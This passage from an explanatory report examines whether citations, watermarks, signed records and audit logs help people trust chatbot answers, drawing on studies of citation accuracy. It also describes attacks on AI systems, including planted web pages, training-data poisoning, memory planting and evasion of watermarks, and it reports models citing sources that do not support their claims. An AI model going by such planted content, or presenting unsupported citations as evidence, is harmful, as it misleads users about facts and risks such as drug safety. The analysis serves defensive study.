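Even if nobody tampers with the confidence figures, they become less useful once the lawyer knows her chatbot is compromised. Suppose an attacker has altered a random 5% of its answers, and the altered answers come with the same stated confidence as the rest. A citation with 99.9% stated confidence now has about a 94.9% chance of being right, and one with 96% has about a 91.2% chance. Before the discovery, she could have left the first unchecked. Now she has to check both, though she could still use the figures to decide which to check first.

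## Can showing where an answer came from support trust?

If a chatbot tells the woman on warfarin to avoid ibuprofen and links to her medicine's official leaflet, she can check the leaflet herself. *Provenance* is the record of where an answer, or the material behind it, came from. It can lead her to evidence outside the model, whereas stated confidence is only the model's own estimate.

People use the word for three different things:

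| Kind of provenance | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sources cited for a claim | The claim appears in a document that the reader can inspect | Whether the document is right, and whether the answer omits something |
| Marks on a text or image | A particular system produced it, or a particular publisher issued it | Whether it is true |
| Records of how a system produced an answer | Which model version, data, instructions and documents the system used | Whether those were sound, and often which of them caused the claim |

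In this example, the link to the leaflet is a citation. A digital signature from the drug's regulator would be a mark, and the chatbot company's log of what the model read before answering would be a record.

### Testing a citation

Researchers usually test whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the sources cover every claim in the answer. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses an example to show why these tests can produce different results. The example is a sentence stating that, among people with two copies of a gene variant linked to iron overload, 28.4% of the men and 1.2% of the women had documented disease from the excess iron.

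Suppose a chatbot gives that sentence as its whole answer, with one link. If the page loads, the source exists. Wu and colleagues would test for support by splitting the sentence into a claim about men and a claim about women. If the page gives the figure for men but none for women, it supports one claim out of two, or 50%. The answer fails the coverage test, which requires an answer's sources to support every claim in it.

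If the page gave both figures, the answer would pass every test. But a woman who wants to know her own risk would also need to know who took part in the study and how old they were. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats it as a separate question whether a source is adequate for the reader's situation and what she intends to do.

None of these tests detects omissions. If the patient asks how much ibuprofen to take, a chatbot could give the correct dose with a perfect citation, never ask about her other medicines, and still score 100%.

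### How often citations fail

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied these tests to seven models with a program called SourceCheckup. The models answered 800 medical questions, and the program checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained at least one statement that their sources didn't support. GPT-4o with web search did better than most, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

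Web search mainly fixed the problem of invented links. In the 2024 version of the study, models without web access produced working links only 40% to 70% of the time, while GPT-4 with search did not have this problem.

GPT-4, a language model, did the judging. On 284 pairs, it agreed with the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time, which was higher than the doctors' average agreement with each other. The method generously counted a statement as supported if any link in the answer supported it, so a reader might have to open every link to find the right one.

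Unsupported statements also seem to cluster in the same answers. Slightly more than half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported. In a sample from the 2024 study, answers contained about 4.6 statements each. If GPT-4o's answers were about that long and 30% of its statements lacked support at random, fewer than one answer in five would have been fully supported. A reader who finds one unsupported statement therefore has reason to be more suspicious of the rest of that answer.

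Newer models still have this problem. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web many times and write a report with citations. They gave the agents 130 questions, and another model judged the citations. These are five of the results:

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
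| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Someone who clicked a link and glanced at the page would nearly always be reassured. She would notice that the specific claim was missing only if she looked for it.

Letting agents search more made their citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on an agent's actions, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. A long report with dozens of links can look more thorough than a short one but be less reliable.

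These percentages probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. The software treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, though it may have applied to only some of them. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. And a claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it.

Other tests have given different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another, drawn from questions people had asked the search company Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The failure rate varies by test and system, but even at 94% accuracy, about one cited claim in 17 would lack support.

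The largest test by human reviewers was the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which built on an earlier BBC study. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers, while 20% had major inaccuracies.

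Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the others. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%. The assistants were also improving. ASIS International notes that the share of answers to questions about BBC news with significant problems fell from 51% in the BBC's February 2025 study to 37% in the later one. Broadcasters have an interest in showing that assistants misuse their work, but they are also well placed to notice when an assistant credits them with something they never reported.

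### Do people open the links?

A citation can increase trust even if nobody checks it. *Human Trust in AI Search*, published in 2025 by Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral of MIT, reports a randomised experiment with a large sample representative of the US population. On average, participants trusted AI search results less than traditional ones, but adding reference links raised their trust, even when the links were wrong or invented. Jacovi and colleagues would call such trust unwarranted. Similarly, the false explanations that people found most convincing in Fan and colleagues' experiment often cited research.

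Li and Aral also tested highlighting that showed how confident the AI was in its results. The highlighting made people less willing to trust and share the information, whether that confidence was high or low. Users should trust an answer more when a well-calibrated system gives it high confidence, so this is a bad sign for using stated confidence to support trust. The drop in trust might still help people who trust chatbots too much, but it would also lead some of them to reject correct answers.

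Among respondents to the Reuters Institute's 2026 news survey who get news from chatbots, 42% say they always or often click through to the original sources, according to Press Gazette. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that only 4% of all respondents do so, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% figure is lower because most respondents don't get news from chatbots at all. About 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, and 42% of 10% is about 4%, so the two figures are consistent.

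Even 42% is probably an overestimate for everyday use, because people may exaggerate how often they check. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) cites a figure of one in four among ChatGPT users, which is also self-reported. In Li and Aral's experiment, people with more trust in AI search clicked more but spent less time evaluating the results, so a click isn't necessarily a careful check.

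A link also helps catch an error only if the reader notices that the page doesn't match the claim. If a quarter of readers open the link and four in five of them notice a mismatch, readers catch 20% of unsupported claims this way. That would be a *d* of only 0.2 in the earlier formula for when to check an answer.

Professionals may check whether a source is reliable without checking whether it supports the model's claim. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, some doctors in the United States and the Netherlands said they looked at how reliable a model's sources were, and that this gave them a sense of security. That check would catch a link to a supplement shop but not a link to a respected journal article that doesn't contain the claim, which seems to be the more common failure.

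### Hidden marks in text

A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies text as the output of a particular system. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a well-known method in 2023, which works as the model writes:

1. Before the software picks each token, it uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the model's vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half.
2. It slightly raises the probability of the green tokens, so the model picks them more often.
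3. Someone with the key can later reconstruct the two halves at each position and count the green tokens.

Ordinary text should contain about 50% green tokens. A 200-token passage would have 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. The chance of ordinary text having 140 or more is less than one in ten million, so a passage with 140 almost certainly came from the watermarked system.

Short answers are much harder to identify. If 14 of 20 tokens are green, the share is the same, but ordinary text would have at least that many about 6% of the time. Facts also leave little room for a watermark, because the software can't change "warfarin" or "400 mg" to add green tokens. Someone can weaken the watermark by having another model reword the text, and anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can leave it out.

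A watermark also survives small edits, which is useful for tracing copied text but bad for detecting a partial attack. Suppose somebody changes "is not safe with warfarin" to "is safe with warfarin" in a 200-token answer. The count of green tokens hardly changes, so the detector still attributes the whole passage to the chatbot, including a claim the chatbot never made.

### Signed records

A digital signature works almost the opposite way. Suppose a drug regulator publishes a leaflet. The regulator's software calculates a *hash*, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter of the leaflet. It puts the hash in a record with the regulator's name and the date, then signs the record with a private key that only the regulator holds. A reader's software verifies the signature with the matching public key, then checks that the leaflet she received has the same hash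 as the one in the record. A certificate from a trusted organisation confirms that the public key belongs to the regulator.

C2PA, an industry standard for photographs, video and other files, uses signed records of this kind, which can also list the editing tools used. A photograph's file can include the record, but plain text has nowhere to store one. If the patient copies a sentence from the leaflet into a message to her sister, the message usually won't include the record. Most honest text has no signature, so her sister can't treat a missing one as evidence of tampering.

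Digital signatures could help detect altered messages. If a chatbot company signed each answer together with the question it had received, and the patient's phone checked the signature, a malicious browser extension couldn't change either without being detected. The check would have to run outside the browser, because the extension might be able to fake a green tick on the screen.

### Europe's marking rules

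Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated audio, images, video and text. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), the requirement has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and companies with systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. It is too early to know how well companies are complying. Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

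The European Commission also published a voluntary code of practice in June. Reed Smith explains that one part covers marking and detection by AI providers, while the other covers visible labels. IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, adds that the law requires clear labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text about matters of public interest. Companies must also tell people when they are interacting with an AI system.

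These rules address deception about whether a machine made something. The woman who asks a chatbot about her tablets already knows that a machine wrote the answer, so she learns nothing from a mark saying so. Marks might help her indirectly if chatbots treated marked web pages with more caution, but an attacker can write the false page by hand or use a model that adds no marks.

### When the source is planted

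Suppose the seller's doctored page falsely states that its brand of ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin. The chatbot repeats the claim and links to the page. The link works and the page supports everything in the answer, so the citation gets a perfect score. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the passage in the source, and the source's reliability. A model that accurately repeated planted falsehoods could therefore do very well on citation tests.

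The link still helps, because the patient may notice that the seller owns the page. She is less likely to notice a problem if the attacker has invented a clinic. More links might make things worse, because the most effective attacks in Chen and colleagues' study used three invented pages that cited one another.

A valid signature on the planted page would show only that the seller published it. Signatures do make impersonation harder, because an attacker couldn't sign a page as the drug regulator without stealing the regulator's key. A chatbot that answered questions about drug interactions only from leaflets the regulator had signed would therefore ignore the invented clinic. It would also ignore many reliable sources that don't sign their pages, and it could still misread a genuine leaflet.

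Links also don't show why a system chose one source over another. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a study by the British think tank IPPR of more than 2,500 links in AI answers about news. On average, 34% of each tool's citations to journalism went to a single outlet. The BBC made up 31% of Perplexity's citations to publishers but didn't appear in ChatGPT's. *The Guardian*, which has a paid content deal with OpenAI, made up 27% of ChatGPT's. It made up 37% of Google Gemini's, so the deal may not explain ChatGPT's choices. Readers can't tell from the links whether it does, just as the woman with £50,000 couldn't see the commission behind her fund recommendation.

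### Cheaper checks

Even so, a good citation can make checking much cheaper. Looking up a case cost the lawyer $20. If a link straight to the relevant paragraph cuts that to $4 and she still catches every false citation, her threshold for skipping the check falls from 0.2% to 0.04%.

If the chatbot gets 0.1% of citations wrong, each citation she doesn't check costs her $10 on average. Checking one wasn't worth $20, but it is worth $4. She now catches the chatbot's errors before they reach the court, even though it is no more accurate than before. Worledge and colleagues found a similar benefit when reviewers of debt cases had an assistant that cited its sources.

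A citation works best if it links to the exact passage. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should connect each key claim to specific evidence, show evidence that contradicts the claim, and keep the effort of checking low. Showing contradictions matters most when a source may be false. If one page reports that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin and the regulator's leaflet warns against combining them, the patient needs to see both.

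A citation can also give her a check she didn't have before. She can't ask a pharmacist at two in the morning, but she can read the leaflet. She doesn't have to follow the chatbot's link, because the box probably contains a printed copy, which an attacker who plants web pages can't change.

### Finding the answers an attack touched

After someone discovers an attack, users need to know which of their earlier answers it affected. Suppose the lawyer has received 1,000 citations from her chatbot when researchers find three doctored pages. Without records, she would have to check all 1,000, for $20,000. If the company's log shows that the model read at least one of those pages while producing 80 of the citations, she could check just those 80, for $1,600.

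By the earlier calculation, she can leave the other 920 alone only if she is more than 96% sure that the researchers found every doctored page.

A list of the sources cited in each answer isn't enough for this, because a page can influence an answer that doesn't cite it. The log needs to include every document the model read, with a copy or hash of each, since the attacker may have restored the original page by the time anyone looks. *From Fluent to Verifiable* notes that a log of an agent's actions may show that it opened a page without showing which claim the page supported. The company would then know which answers to recheck, but not which sentence to suspect.

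How much a log narrows the search depends on the attack. If someone planted a memory, the company can find when the entry appeared and check the answers that user got afterward. If someone poisoned the training data, the company can identify every model version trained on it, but those versions could have given millions of answers, and the log won't show which ones the poisoned text influenced. The company would have to search for answers on the affected subject, such as ibuprofen and warfarin.

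The company also controls the log, and in some cases the company or one of its employees is responsible for the manipulation. When someone altered Grok's hidden instructions, outsiders had to rely on xAI's account of what happened. One safeguard is to have each log entry include a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. If an outside auditor regularly receives the latest hash, the company can't secretly rewrite old entries, though it could still leave something out when it first makes an entry.

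Warning users also requires keeping information about them. A company can't tell the patient that her answer about ibuprofen was false unless it has recorded that her account received it, and that record reveals something about her health. The company could limit the privacy risk by storing only which accounts received answers based on which pages, and deleting the list after a few months. That would be long enough for many warnings to be useful. Even if the patient has already taken the tablets, she can stop, watch for signs of bleeding and call her doctor.
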